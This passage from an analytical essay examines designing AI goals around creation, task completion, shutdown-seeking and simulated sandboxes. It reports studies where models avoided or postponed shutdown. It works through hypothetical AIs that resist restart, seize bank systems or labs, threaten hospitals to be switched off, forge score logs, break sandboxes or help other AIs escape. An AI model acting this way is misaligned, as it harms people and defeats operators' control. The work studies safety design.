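The creators must also be prepared to build nothing. Suppose they are certain to build one of ten designs, prefer compliant ones, and choose at random if all ten look alike. A design that complied while the others stayed idle would be certain to be built, but if all ten reason the same way, they will all comply or all stay idle. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of being built either way, so none has a motive to comply. A commenter on Soares's essay described a related problem for creators in a hurry, who might discard one AI after another in search of better terms. The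 AIs could all foresee this and settle on the same low offer.

Other commenters disputed how far Soares's conclusion goes. One accepted that decision theory won't win humanity a large share of the universe, but thought a misaligned AI might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what people want. This commenter also thought such an AI could still kill an enormous number of people along the way. Another concluded that small bargains would work if the creators couldn't be manipulated, had a perfect box and could fully read the mind of an AI that wanted to be read. Soares doesn't rule this out, but answers that anyone able to read an AI's mind that well could probably build one that does good without a bargain.

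This last point also applies to the creation goal. To use it, developers would have to give an AI exactly one goal, with no trace of any other, and a decision theory of their choice. If they could do that, they could probably give the AI a goal they liked better.

### Selecting for one thing and wanting another

According to the 2011 entry, the AI will try to act on what it believes are its creators' wishes. But wishes that played no part in the decision to build it did not affect its chance of being created. A UDT agent therefore has a motive to be what its creators *selected for*, which may differ from what they wanted.

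Suppose a company wants a medical AI that finds safe drugs, and builds whichever design it expects to produce the most drugs that pass a short trial. A design that finds drugs that work quickly but cause harm ten years later does well by that standard. The AI may understand that the company would be horrified by these drugs, but it would still be motivated to find them.

Soares's essay describes a similar gap in training. People label examples of behavior as good or bad, and they mistakenly label some bad examples good. An AI that looks back at its training data might conclude that it should pursue whatever people would label good, including bad behavior they would mistake for good. One commenter found this confusing, because a superintelligence would surely know what people had meant. Another replied that the issue is which behavior the labels actually marked as good, whatever people intended.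 For a creation goal, the equivalent of the labels is the test used to decide whether to build the AI.

For creators who want an AI that does nothing, UDT is a better choice than causal reasoning, even though the 2011 entry introduced a non-causal theory to get the AI to act. Suppose they build only designs that they predict, with 90 percent accuracy, will do nothing. The earlier values of 0.9 and 0.1 then swap, and a UDT agent has a motive of 0.8 to stay idle. A causal reasoner would stay idle only if its tie-breaking rule happened to favor inaction.

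The drawback is that these creators can't easily change their minds. They built the machine because they expected it to stay idle, so it would have a motive to refuse if they later asked it to work. Any later wish raises the same difficulty. For example, if a firm built a UDT agent in March to run a factory and wanted to close the factory in June, the agent would have a motive to keep it open.

| What the firm selected for in March | What the AI has a motive to do in June |
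|---|---|
| Runs the factory until someone tells it to stop | Stop |
| Runs the factory for a full year, whatever happens | Keep going |
| Runs the factory well for its first month | Nothing in particular |

A careful firm would select for an AI that accepts later instructions. To do this, it would have to predict how the AI behaves when an instruction conflicts with its original task. Such conflicts may be rare, and the firm may never have observed one. Even if the firm succeeds, it has only made an AI that follows whoever gives the instructions, and those people may have bad intentions or may have taken over the firm.

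In the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB raised a human version of this problem, writing that some parents must have been confident of how their child would turn out and wouldn't have had the child otherwise. In a few of those families the expectations would be repugnant, but by the essay's reasoning the child would still have some reason to live up to them.

### Other possible creators

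A UDT agent with a creation goal can also come under the influence of people who never created it. Suppose a company and a criminal gang both have the design for the AI. The AI's prior assigns a 60 percent chance that the company will decide whether to build it and a 40 percent chance that the gang will. The AI's utility function counts creation by either.

If each group cares only about how the AI behaves in its own hands, there is no conflict, because the AI can serve whichever group made it. But the gang could decide to build the AI only if the gang predicts that the AI would steal the company's data in the histories where the *company* builds it.

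Suppose the company built the AI, the gang built nothing, and the AI knows this. A UDT agent still judges its policy from the prior, where the gang might have been its creator. If both groups predict with 90 percent accuracy, loyalty to the company is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and betraying it is worth 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, so the AI stays loyal.

More generally, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that the company and the gang get to decide, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ their accuracies. The motive for loyalty is

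$$p_A(2q_A - 1) - p_B(2q_B - 1)$$

If the company is right only 60 percent of the time and the gang 99 percent, this comes to 0.12 − 0.392 = −0.272, and the AI steals the data. The gang has won control of the AI without paying anything, by being the better predictor. An AI with other goals would weigh the harm of the theft against this motive, but an AI with only a creation goal has no reason to consider that harm. A causal reasoner would ignore the gang.

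Soares's essay offers one possible defense. He argues that agents of this kind don't give in to threats, because giving in invites more of them, though he describes this view as a fairly strong guess. If the gang would have built the AI anyway and added its condition only to gain control, a policy of ignoring such conditions might remove its reason to set them. The policy wouldn't help against a gang that wanted the AI only as a thief, since that gang would not build an AI that refused.

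How much weight the gang gets depends on how far back the prior goes. If the AI forgets only what its possible creators decided, and still knows who was in a position to build it, the gang may hardly count. If it forgets more, it has more possible creators to satisfy. A commenter on Soares's essay hoped that a fully worked-out UDT would go back to a point where an agent doesn't know which agent it is, and so might take everyone's interests into account. The same commenter quoted a passage about where this should stop, and whether an agent should go back to not knowing its own values or the facts of arithmetic. The designer of an AI with a creation goal has to decide how far back to go, because that determines whose conditions the AI will meet.

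A simpler remedy is to name the creators in the utility function, so that the AI values only creation by the company. The gang can then offer nothing the AI values. With 90 percent accuracy, loyalty is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and betrayal 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

This doesn't deal with people who influenced the company. Suppose a bank lent the company the money to build the AI, and would have refused if it had expected the AI to treat the bank's competitors fairly. The AI then has a motive to treat them unfairly, whatever the company would prefer. The chip supplier, the regulator and the engineer who wrote the final test may also have had conditions. HonoreDB found this the most frightening part of the argument when applied to humans. Many factors go into making a person exist, and the reasoning seems to leave the person beholden to all of them.

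Later AIs are less of a threat. A commenter on Soares's essay imagined an AI that wants paperclips and is bargaining with its creators for half the universe. It knows that if it refuses, they will release another AI, which wants staples. Without communicating, the two AIs could reach a deal in which the first refuses the creators' terms and the second, once free, fills three quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. Both do better than they would under the creators' terms, and the creators get nothing. An AI that values only having been created gains nothing from such a deal, because a later AI can't have created it. But if its utility function counted copies, the later AI could offer to make some.

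## Goals met by one easy act

A completion goal gives the AI one thing to do. A designer might choose a small task in the hope that the AI will do it at once and then have no motive to act, as if it had a creation goal from that moment on. But as with the bell that had to ring at some time, the AI is never completely sure it has finished, so it may still have a motive to act. Several proposals try to get around this, and the most developed make the AI's own shutdown the task.

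### A utility function that can only rise

The AI in the dispute of November 2009 had this utility function:

$$U(n, x_n) = \max\left(U(n-1, x_{n-1}),\; -x_n^2\right)$$

Here $n$ counts the ticks of the computer's clock, and $x_n$ is a number that another program or the AI's keepers feed in at tick $n$. The utility at each tick is the larger of $-x_n^2$ and the utility at the previous tick.

| Tick | Input $x_n$ | $-x_n^2$ | Utility |
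|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −9 | −9 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | −16 | −4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | −25 | 0 |

Utility never falls, because the larger of two numbers can't be smaller than either of them. It can't rise above zero, because $-x_n^2$ is never positive. After tick 5, no input can change the utility.

The proposer wanted to make it easy for the AI to "bliss out". An AI clever enough to seize control of the input would set it to zero and then stop acting for good. The function takes a maximum so that one tick at zero is enough. If utility were just $-x_n^2$, the AI would have to keep the input at zero on every later tick, and anyone who might change it would be a threat.

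The critic doubted that $x_n$ had a clear meaning. The critic argued that a planner's utility function has to be about the world, so it must identify exactly one input device, and the AI might keep refining its idea of what that device is. The proposer answered that the function refers only to a number inside the software, wherever that number comes from.

That settles which device counts, but it doesn't remove the AI's doubt. A physical memory chip stores both the number and the utility from the previous tick. If the AI values the number now stored, it has a reason to protect the chip, because a fault could turn the 0 back into −4. If it values the input having been zero at least once, it has a reason to set the input to zero again, in case the first attempt failed.

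The proposer also described a version without the maximum, in which the computer skips more processor cycles as utility gets closer to zero. At zero, the AI would practically be off. Seizing the input had to be much easier than rewriting the program to escape the slowdown, so that the AI would reach its reward while it was still too limited to prevent the slowdown. The proposer admitted that this wouldn't stop a superintelligence, but thought it would probably stop an AI of human ability.

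### Two proposals from 2011

One completion goal in *The Friendly AI Game* was to deposit $100 and then shut down. A player defined shutting down as becoming unable to act or even calculate until someone outside acts on the AI in a specific way. To make sure the AI would shut down, the player suggested assigning infinite utility to being off once the task was complete.

If shutting down had infinite utility, a plan with a 99 percent chance of ending in shutdown and a plan with a 1 percent chance would both have infinite expected utility, so the AI would have no motive to choose the better one. Giving the goal a finite utility, 1 if the AI makes the deposit and shuts down and 0 otherwise, avoids this problem.

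Another player proposed hiding a switch inside the AI's simulated universe. The AI's utility is a 32-bit integer, which can't go above about 2.1 billion. The switch sets utility to that maximum and then halts everything. The instructions for finding it are outside the simulation, where an escaped AI could easily read them. An escaped AI should therefore go back in, use the switch and stop.

Other players looked for ways this could go wrong. If escape is too easy, the AI halts before it does anything useful. If it's too hard, the AI may guess that it lives in a universe of this kind and look for the switch without escaping. During its research, it might simulate large numbers of suffering minds, or accidentally build a second AI that escapes and doesn't look for the switch. The easiest way to escape might also start a war.

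One player couldn't see why the AI would ever do anything except look for the switch, even if other tasks earned some utility. If curing a disease earns a million units of utility, the AI will still prefer a plan that raises its chance of finding the switch by 0.05 percentage points, because that increase is worth more.

### The last thousandth

Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if $100 reaches a certain bank account and 0 otherwise. It makes the transfer and is 99.9 percent sure that the money arrived, so its expected utility is 0.999. A further step that removed 99 percent of the remaining doubt would raise its expected utility by 0.00099, to 0.99999, so the AI has a motive to take that step.

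In general, if the AI gives success a probability of $p$ and a step removes a fraction $f$ of the remaining doubt, the step is worth

$$f\,(1 - p)$$

which is more than zero whenever $p$ is less than 1. The step might be a phone call to the bank. But if taking over the bank's computers and locking out its staff would remove slightly more doubt than a phone call, the AI prefers to do that, since its utility function has no term for the staff. All such steps together can never be worth more than 0.001, but nothing in the utility function counts against them.

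A designer could add a penalty for acting. If every step carries a penalty of 0.0001, the AI still takes the first one, which is worth 0.00099, but then stops because nothing after it can be worth more than 0.00001. The hard part is deciding what to penalize. If the penalty is for using electricity, the AI may release a computer virus because that uses less electricity than an audit. Penalizing harm requires a definition of harm, which a simple goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

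Telling the AI to treat differences under 0.05 as ties doesn't solve the problem either. Making the transfer would count as equally good whether or not the AI then seized the bank, so the AI would have no motive to seize it or to refrain from seizing it.

The best-known version of this argument is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call the resulting behavior "entrenchment" and derive it from three assumptions: the AI maximizes expected utility, never gives probability zero to anything that could have turned out otherwise, and values only meeting or exceeding some target. In their example, an AI with a target of a thousand paperclips has made a million and is 99.999 percent sure it has succeeded. It still has a reason to make more and to keep checking, until its use of resources brings it into competition with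 humanity.

Changing the target to exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make extras, since they would spoil the result, but the AI can still recount the thousand repeatedly. A deadline may help more, as it did in the example of the bell at noon, but Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI unsure of the date could keep working after the deadline.

### Checking and guarding

Opening a log was worth nothing to an AI with a creation goal, but an AI with a completion goal can act on what it finds. Suppose the account must receive exactly $100, so the AI can't simply send the money twice. If a perfect check finds that the transfer failed, the AI can try again, again with a 99.9 percent chance of success. Checking first is therefore worth

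$$0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.999999$$

compared with 0.999 for leaving things alone. A real check can be wrong, so the AI also has a reason to check the instrument it used, and then whatever it used to check the instrument.

Requiring the AI to shut down afterward stops it from checking the account itself, but the bank might reverse the payment next week. If the goal is for the money to stay in the account, the AI has a reason to leave a helper behind, such as a program that watches the account and blocks withdrawals, and the helper has no instructions about when to stop.

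A player in the 2011 game suggested that tiny machines might keep working. The player who had defined shutdown assumed that the AI would control them and could shut them down too. This led to the objection that "shut down anything you have control over" sounds like the sort of event people want to avoid. For example, if the AI had taken control of a country's power stations to protect its deposit, it would switch them off.

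Any goal that includes shutdown depends on what the word covers. Goldstein and Robinson discuss several of the possibilities below.

| What the AI counts as success | What it may have a motive to do |
|---|---|
| This program stops at least once | Stop, but leave any helpers running |
| This program stops for a while, with other goals to pursue later | Protect itself while it is off |
| This program stays off for good | Prevent anyone from restarting it |
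| Every copy and similar version stops | Destroy all of them, wherever they might be |
| As many shutdowns as possible | Get people to restart it again and again |

They expect less trouble from an AI that wants permanent shutdown than from one that wants a pause, because the second might set up cyber defenses before pausing. But an AI that wants to stay off has a reason to prevent a later restart. If there's a 30 percent chance that engineers will restart it, destroying its own code or the laboratory could raise its chance of staying off by up to 30 percentage points. Wording the goal as shutting down at least once seems safer.

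### Unfinished work in current models

An AI with a completion goal has the usual reason to stay switched on until it finishes. People often give language models a single task, and researchers have tested what the models do when someone interrupts that task.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which thirteen models were working through a list of math problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the most capable avoided the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Telling the models to allow shutdown nearly ended the avoidance in two of the three, but not in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind tested three leading models and ended it completely by explaining how to shut down. The original result doesn't surprise Thorstad, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown was more than an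 interruption. A completion goal would lead an AI to resist shutdown in the same situation.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less resistance in a larger set of tests built from recordings of programming work. Each test replayed part of a recording to a model, inserted a request to stop, and let the model check the request's signature. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the models refused, postponed or carried on working in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of responses, depending on the kind of work. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

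In 26 to 34 percent of the non-compliant responses, depending on the kind of work, the model cited unfinished work, arguing that the task came first or was nearly done. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished bug fix. When the request mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry.

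A model's stated reason isn't necessarily the cause of its behavior. The tests also end at the model's reply, so they can't show whether a model that had finished would take drastic steps to make sure it had met its goal.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) comes closer to testing a shutdown goal. The experiment changes a very small model's internal activity to shift its choices in invented scenarios from KEEP to STOP, in a way meant to leave its other answers unchanged. According to the paper, choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation. By the same reasoning, a model that chooses STOP need not have shutdown as a goal. Accepting shutdown is also different from seeking it.

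### Rewards below zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI itself. They found that AIXI seeks or avoids its own end depending on the range of numbers its designer uses for rewards.

AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing more and never acts again. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $a$ is the agent's next action, the probability of death is

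$$L = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

where $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability of observing $e$. For example, if the agent gives 0.6 to seeing a green light, 0.3 to seeing a red one and nothing to any other observation, it gives 0.1 to dying.

They prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 at every later step, without anyone having to program in that zero. If the agent can die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.7 at each, and later rewards aren't discounted, living is worth 7 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth 10 × (−0.3) = −3, but dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

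Adding 100 to all of the garden robot's utilities changed nothing, but here the value of death does not change when the rewards do. The proofs cover an agent that already knows how its environment works and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. The agent takes that action if all its rewards are negative, and avoids it if none are negative and some other action is worth more than zero.

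An agent that has to learn about its environment becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives, even if the danger is real. If it starts out thinking that a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step are equally likely, then after surviving 20 steps it gives the dangerous world a probability of only 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11 percent. Only its own death would correct this, and it can't learn from that. An agent that wanted to die and kept trying an unreliable switch would gradually come to doubt that the switch works, though it might still expect an untried one to work.

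Martin and colleagues suggest using such an agent as a tripwire, a safeguard that shuts an AI down when it becomes too capable. Ordinary tripwires require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever AI may find a way around. An AI with negative rewards would aim to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They add that such an AI would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself is a significant challenge.

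### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson turn this suggestion into a general plan. They would give an AI the single terminal goal of being shut down, then place it in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents it from shutting itself down until it develops a dangerous ability. Its operators would offer to shut it down in exchange for useful work.

If the designers worry about hacking, they can put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI then works for access to the safe unless it can break the code, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down, so that if it learns to disobey, it shuts itself down first.

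One argument for the plan is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. It could mean, for instance, that the AI's use of computing power falls below some threshold. Developers could also train for it by giving the AI a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the AI might then come to value pressing the button, and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might avoid this problem.

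They also argue that a shutdown goal mostly avoids entrenchment. Once an AI has shut down, it can't worry about whether it succeeded, the way an AI that has made a thousand paperclips can worry that it miscounted. An AI also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because having any belief means it is still running. Any entrenchment would have to come before the AI tries to shut down.

The AI might also prepare before pressing the button, to make shutdown more likely. Goldstein and Robinson consider this in a footnote. Suppose the button works with probability 0.999, and the engineers would lock it away forever after a failed attempt. If the AI took over the building first, the button would work with probability 0.99999. But if the takeover has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the engineers would then lock the button away too, the chance of shutdown is 0.95 × 0.99999, or about 0.95.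 The AI therefore does better to press the button immediately, which is essentially Goldstein and Robinson's answer. That answer holds only while people can still stop the AI. If the takeover would fail once in 10,000 attempts, taking over first gives a probability of about 0.9999, and the AI prefers it.

### Misbehaving to be shut down

An AI that wants to be off may try to frighten or annoy people into turning it off. Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015 in *Corrigibility*, a paper on AIs that accept correction. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that should draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures so that its users will switch it off.

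Suppose the AI expects honest work to earn shutdown with probability 0.95, because its owners might break their promise and keep a useful machine running. If a threat would get it shut down with probability 0.99, it makes the threat. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers can change those odds. They could respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, reducing the AI's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to manipulate anyone, but still short of its goal of full shutdown. If the AI still finds a way to misbehave, it usually shuts down as a result, and the designers can improve the environment before they try again.

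This seems adequate for disturbing pictures, but it is less convincing for serious threats, because the AI can choose whichever act makes people most eager to turn it off. A company could keep a rude program running at low power for a week, but would find that much harder with a program about to attack a hospital's computers. An AI that understood this would have a motive to threaten the hospital.

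People disagree about whether it is a fault for an AI to seek its own shutdown. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem requires that an agent neither prevent its shutdown button from being pressed nor cause it to be pressed. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause it, since he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

An AI that wanted to shut down would also be easy for outsiders to stop, because it would have no reason to question a forged request. In a separate test with no signatures to check, Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests in files that models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, although it had no goal of shutting down.

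*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that seeks to shut itself down "fairly safe" but not very useful, because it will shut down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson suggest developing and testing AIs with the shutdown goal, then building versions with other goals for general use. They concede that these later versions would lack the tripwire, and that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its goal, since losing the goal would make it less likely to shut down.

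If the operators demand paperclips in return for shutdown, the AI may build other AIs to help make the paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build safe ones, because a helper with the wrong goal could be as unpredictable for the AI as for people. But the AI has reason to avoid only dangers that might interfere with its shutdown. A helper that behaved well until the AI was shut down and then attacked people would not conflict with the AI's goal.

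### Two nested sandboxes

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes a layout for the unfriendly environment. The AI starts in an inner sandbox within an outer one, with a simple, fast shutdown button between them. The designers make the inner sandbox just strong enough that an AI able to break out of it would worry them. They make the outer one as hard and slow to break as they can. The AI does its work through a narrow interface, such as text messages.

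The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and gracefully, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't. A very capable AI should break out of the inner sandbox, press the shutdown button and do nothing else, while a less capable one gives up on shutting down and does helpful work. The design relies on the same gap in ability as the 2009 proposal, since reaching the reward has to be easier than doing damage.

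Designers need to give the AI a separate easy way to meet its goal for each dangerous ability it might have. Conitzer suggests a public website that shuts down the AI the first time anyone visits. An AI that gains free access to the web, or can talk a person into visiting the site, can then meet its goal immediately. If the designers fear manipulation, they can open the inner sandbox to any AI that solves certain puzzles about what people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

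The AI might spend all its time looking for a way out. If shutdown takes absolute priority, another hour's search with a one-in-a-billion chance of success is worth more to it than any amount of work. Conitzer thinks designers can get the AI to give up soon and work instead, for example by weighting the two goals. If shutdown is worth 1,000 and an hour's work is worth 1, the AI stops searching once an hour's search has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. But with weights, an AI that can already reach the button may finish the work before pressing it, to collect both rewards, possibly making large changes to the world in between. The goal therefore has to reward speed too. Conitzer warns that an AI trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown anyway.

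The wording of the primary goal also matters. Conitzer suggests that the goal be to press the button and thereby shut down. An AI that values only pressing the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one that values only shutting down may do so by a terrible method, such as blowing up the world.

He gives an informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI. He assumes that for every dangerous combination of abilities, some lower combination is enough to reach the button, and that people will test an AI whose abilities lie between the two before they build anything stronger. He also assumes that this AI will press the button at once and that people will then stop building more capable AIs.

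For example, suppose an AI with scores of 9 for persuasion and 3 for hacking is dangerous, and scores of 5 and 2 are enough to escape the inner sandbox. A test model with scores of 7 and 2.5 would shut itself down, which would warn people. If developers jump straight from a persuasion score of 4 to one of 9, they get no warning.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and says the proof is meant to make them explicit. The last one looks especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps turning itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it back on, and competitors may take larger risks to get ahead. A sandbox that holds for a long time is also dangerous, because people could come to depend on the AI for years before it found its way out. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves.

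He presents the shutdown goal as an addition to other safety methods. Even if the designers overlook one dangerous ability, another might emerge first and lead the AI to press the button.

### Helping other AIs shut down

More than one AI may have this goal. Conitzer notes that under EDT or FDT, such an AI might act in the outside world to help similar AIs shut down before shutting itself down. It doesn't value their shutdown, but helping them is good evidence that AIs like it help one another, which makes its own shutdown more likely. A CDT agent wouldn't do this, because helping others doesn't cause anyone to help it.

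Suppose two identical AIs are in different laboratories, and each has a 0.5 probability of reaching its own button. If their shared policy is to stop as soon as they can, each shuts down with probability 0.5. If the first to get out always frees the other before it stops, each shuts down unless both fail, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A UDT agent, or an FDT agent that compares policies in the same way, has a motive to help because the policy of helping raises its probability of shutdown by 0.25.

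Whether an EDT agent has reason to help depends on what it already knows, as it did with the creation goal. If it has reached the button and is certain that the button works, shutdown has a probability of 1 whether or not it helps. If it thinks the button works only 90 percent of the time, it may still need the other AI. Suppose that an AI that helps can expect its counterpart to shut it down in half the cases where its button fails. Helping as well as pressing the button then gives a shutdown probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 0.9 for only pressing the button.

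The help might be to break into another laboratory, which the inner sandbox was supposed to prevent. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down *without outside help from other AIs*. In the example, a rescue would no longer count as success, so neither AI would gain anything from a policy of rescuing the other.

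## Goals confined to a simulated or abstract world

A shutdown goal limits how long an AI wants to act, while other proposals try to limit where its goals apply. In these proposals, the AI has motives like any ordinary agent, but only to change things inside a sandbox.

*The Friendly AI Game* starts from a crude version of this idea, an AI that cares only about one small area. Suppose an AI cares only about a single village, and each truckload of steel from outside would improve the village and add 0.001 to the AI's utility. If the nearest steel is in a bridge 50 miles away, the AI has a motive to take the bridge apart, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. It also has a motive to disarm anyone who might one day threaten the village.

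A confined goal is harmless only if nothing outside the boundary can affect what the AI values inside it. A mathematical world might meet that condition, but no piece of land does.

### An AI in the Game of Life

In *The Friendly AI Game*, cousin_it proposed putting the AI in a universe like the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The starting pattern and these rules determine everything that follows. Patterns of cells can work as a computer, so in principle an AI could be a pattern in the grid.

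The AI is certain that this universe is the only one. Its goal is to spell out the answer to a formally specified question at a fixed spot in the grid. People run the universe for many ticks, stop it and read the spot. If $S$ is the starting pattern and $F$ is the rule for one tick, the utility function after $n$ ticks is

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the spot in } F^n(S) \text{ holds a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

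The answer to the question might be a short proof of a theorem or the factors of a very long number. To find it, the AI might fill the grid with computing machinery made of cells, much as the oracle in the same thread filled the solar system with computing machinery.

Another player thought this was just a theorem prover, because an AI that knows nothing about the real world can't translate a book into Finnish or work out how to make money. cousin_it replied that an AI in a simulated universe can be as intelligent as one in the real world, and can improve itself. The other player pointed out that a theorem prover can also improve itself, by writing a provably better prover and handing over control. cousin_it's remaining reason for using the grid was that it gives "actions" and "utility functions" an exact meaning. The AI can contain a complete description of itself as a pattern in the grid,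 and its goal can refer to states of the same grid. This helps anyone who wants to prove things about the AI, but it doesn't make the AI more useful than a good theorem prover.

The AI's own decisions follow from $S$ and $F$, so to compare two options it has to suppose that its program outputs something it might not actually output. Schwarz doubted that this kind of supposition has a clear meaning. UDT, which began by treating an agent as a program inside a world-program, was meant for this situation.

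### The structure, the computer and the score

When people run the grid on a real computer, a goal like "the correct answer appears at the spot" could refer to any of three things.

| What the goal is about | What counts as success | Can an act outside the sandbox raise utility? |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical structure | The rules and starting pattern lead to a correct answer | No |
| The computer that runs it | The memory that stands for the spot holds a correct answer | Yes, by protecting or rewriting the memory |
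| The score people record | The log lists the answer as correct | Yes, by changing the log or deceiving whoever keeps it |

The rules and the starting pattern determine the contents of the grid at tick 1,000, even if no computer runs that far. The millionth digit of pi is likewise the same whether or not anyone calculates it. An AI that values only the structure therefore can't gain anything by preventing a shutdown at tick 500.

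Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its program leads to a correct answer, and a 10 percent chance that a power cut ends the run early. For a goal about the structure, expected utility is 0.8 with or without a backup generator. For a goal about the computer, it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 without a generator, so a generator that rules out power cuts is worth 0.08. For a goal about the score, it is also 0.72 if the AI works honestly. If the AI could forge the log with a 99 percent chance of success, forging would add 0.27 to its expected utility, and it wouldn't need to answer the question at all.

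A goal meant to concern only an abstract structure can easily be worded so that it concerns the computer instead. What a program would print is a mathematical fact, and it stays the same whether or not any machine finishes running the program. But if the AI's goal is for the program to be run, the goal depends on events in the world, and the AI has a motive to protect the machine.

### Faults in the simulator

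cousin_it's design is about the structure, but a real computer still has to run it, and real computers make mistakes. Suppose a certain pattern of cells, repeated quickly enough, disturbs a memory chip so that a nearby dead cell comes to life. An AI that learns from observation might take this for a law of its universe and build machines that rely on it. One player made this objection by comparing it to the way people exploit quantum mechanics without thinking that they are breaking out of their universe. The AI's actions would then reach the hardware even though it had no concept of hardware.

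cousin_it answered that the objection assumes a different kind of certainty. An AI that believes "whatever I observe is all that exists" could discover strange new laws. cousin_it's AI believes that one particular mathematical structure is all that exists, and it gives no probability at all to strange properties. cousin_it also suggested starting the AI in a universe that is empty apart from its own machinery and giving it complete knowledge of the starting state. It would then have no need for theories about what it sees.

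This does keep the AI from ever believing in an outside world, but it leaves open what the AI does after a fault. Let $K$ be the belief that the structure is exactly as described, and let $E$ be the observation of a cell that breaks the rules. By the usual formula for updating on evidence,

$$P(K \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(E)} = \frac{0 \times 1}{0}$$

which has no value. Armstrong's correction for indifference ran into the same problem when the AI learned that an event was impossible. What happens next depends on how the software deals with the error. It might halt, which is harmless, or it might carry on with a meaningless number.

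Another user, Johnicholas, imagined a cosmic ray causing a fault that leads the AI to the truth. The AI might also wonder why it has such an odd goal and conclude that its universe is a small part of something larger. cousin_it replied that unreliable hardware is a problem for every AI. That's true, but an ordinary AI can learn that its hardware is failing and allow for it, whereas this one can't consider the possibility.

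A different player proposed computing every cell at least twice and halting whenever the results disagree. If one computation in $10^{15}$ goes wrong, a run of $10^{18}$ cell updates would contain about 1,000 faults. With every cell computed twice, a fault would go undetected only if both computations failed, so the expected number of undetected faults would be $10^{18} \times 10^{-30} = 10^{-12}$. The results would also disagree about 2,000 times, so a long run would need to recompute those cells instead of halting. This assumes that the two computations fail independently. A bug in the simulator, or a pattern that disturbs both memory chips in the same way, would produce two identical wrong results.

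Armstrong takes nearly the opposite approach in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*. His AI considers two hypotheses. Under $H_1$ its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and under $H_2$ random bits in that world sometimes flip. From outside, such a flip means that the real world is interfering with the program. The AI has a button that ends the virtual world, and it maximizes

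$$u^* = r^{T}\left[(u \mid H_1) + (2 \mid H_2)\right]$$

where $u$ is its ordinary utility, between 0 and 1, $T$ is the time at which it presses the button, and $r$ is slightly less than 1, so that delay reduces the total. The brackets give it $u$ if the model is correct and 2 if it isn't.

Suppose $r$ is 0.99 and one more tick of work would raise $u$ from 0.5 to 0.51. If the AI is sure of its model, pressing now is worth 0.5 and pressing a tick later is worth 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.505, so it keeps working. If it assigns bit flips a probability of 0.5, pressing now is worth 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and waiting a tick is worth about 1.242, so it presses. In this example, it switches from working to pressing when the probability of bit flips reaches about 20 percent.

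This seems safer than total certainty because a fault becomes a reason to stop. A player in the 2011 thread similarly suggested surrounding the sandbox with a simulated "moat" and shutting everything down if anything in the moat changed. But 2 is more than the AI can ever get from its work, so if it found a way to cause bit flips, it might cause them on purpose before pressing the button. Armstrong says the formula could probably be improved.

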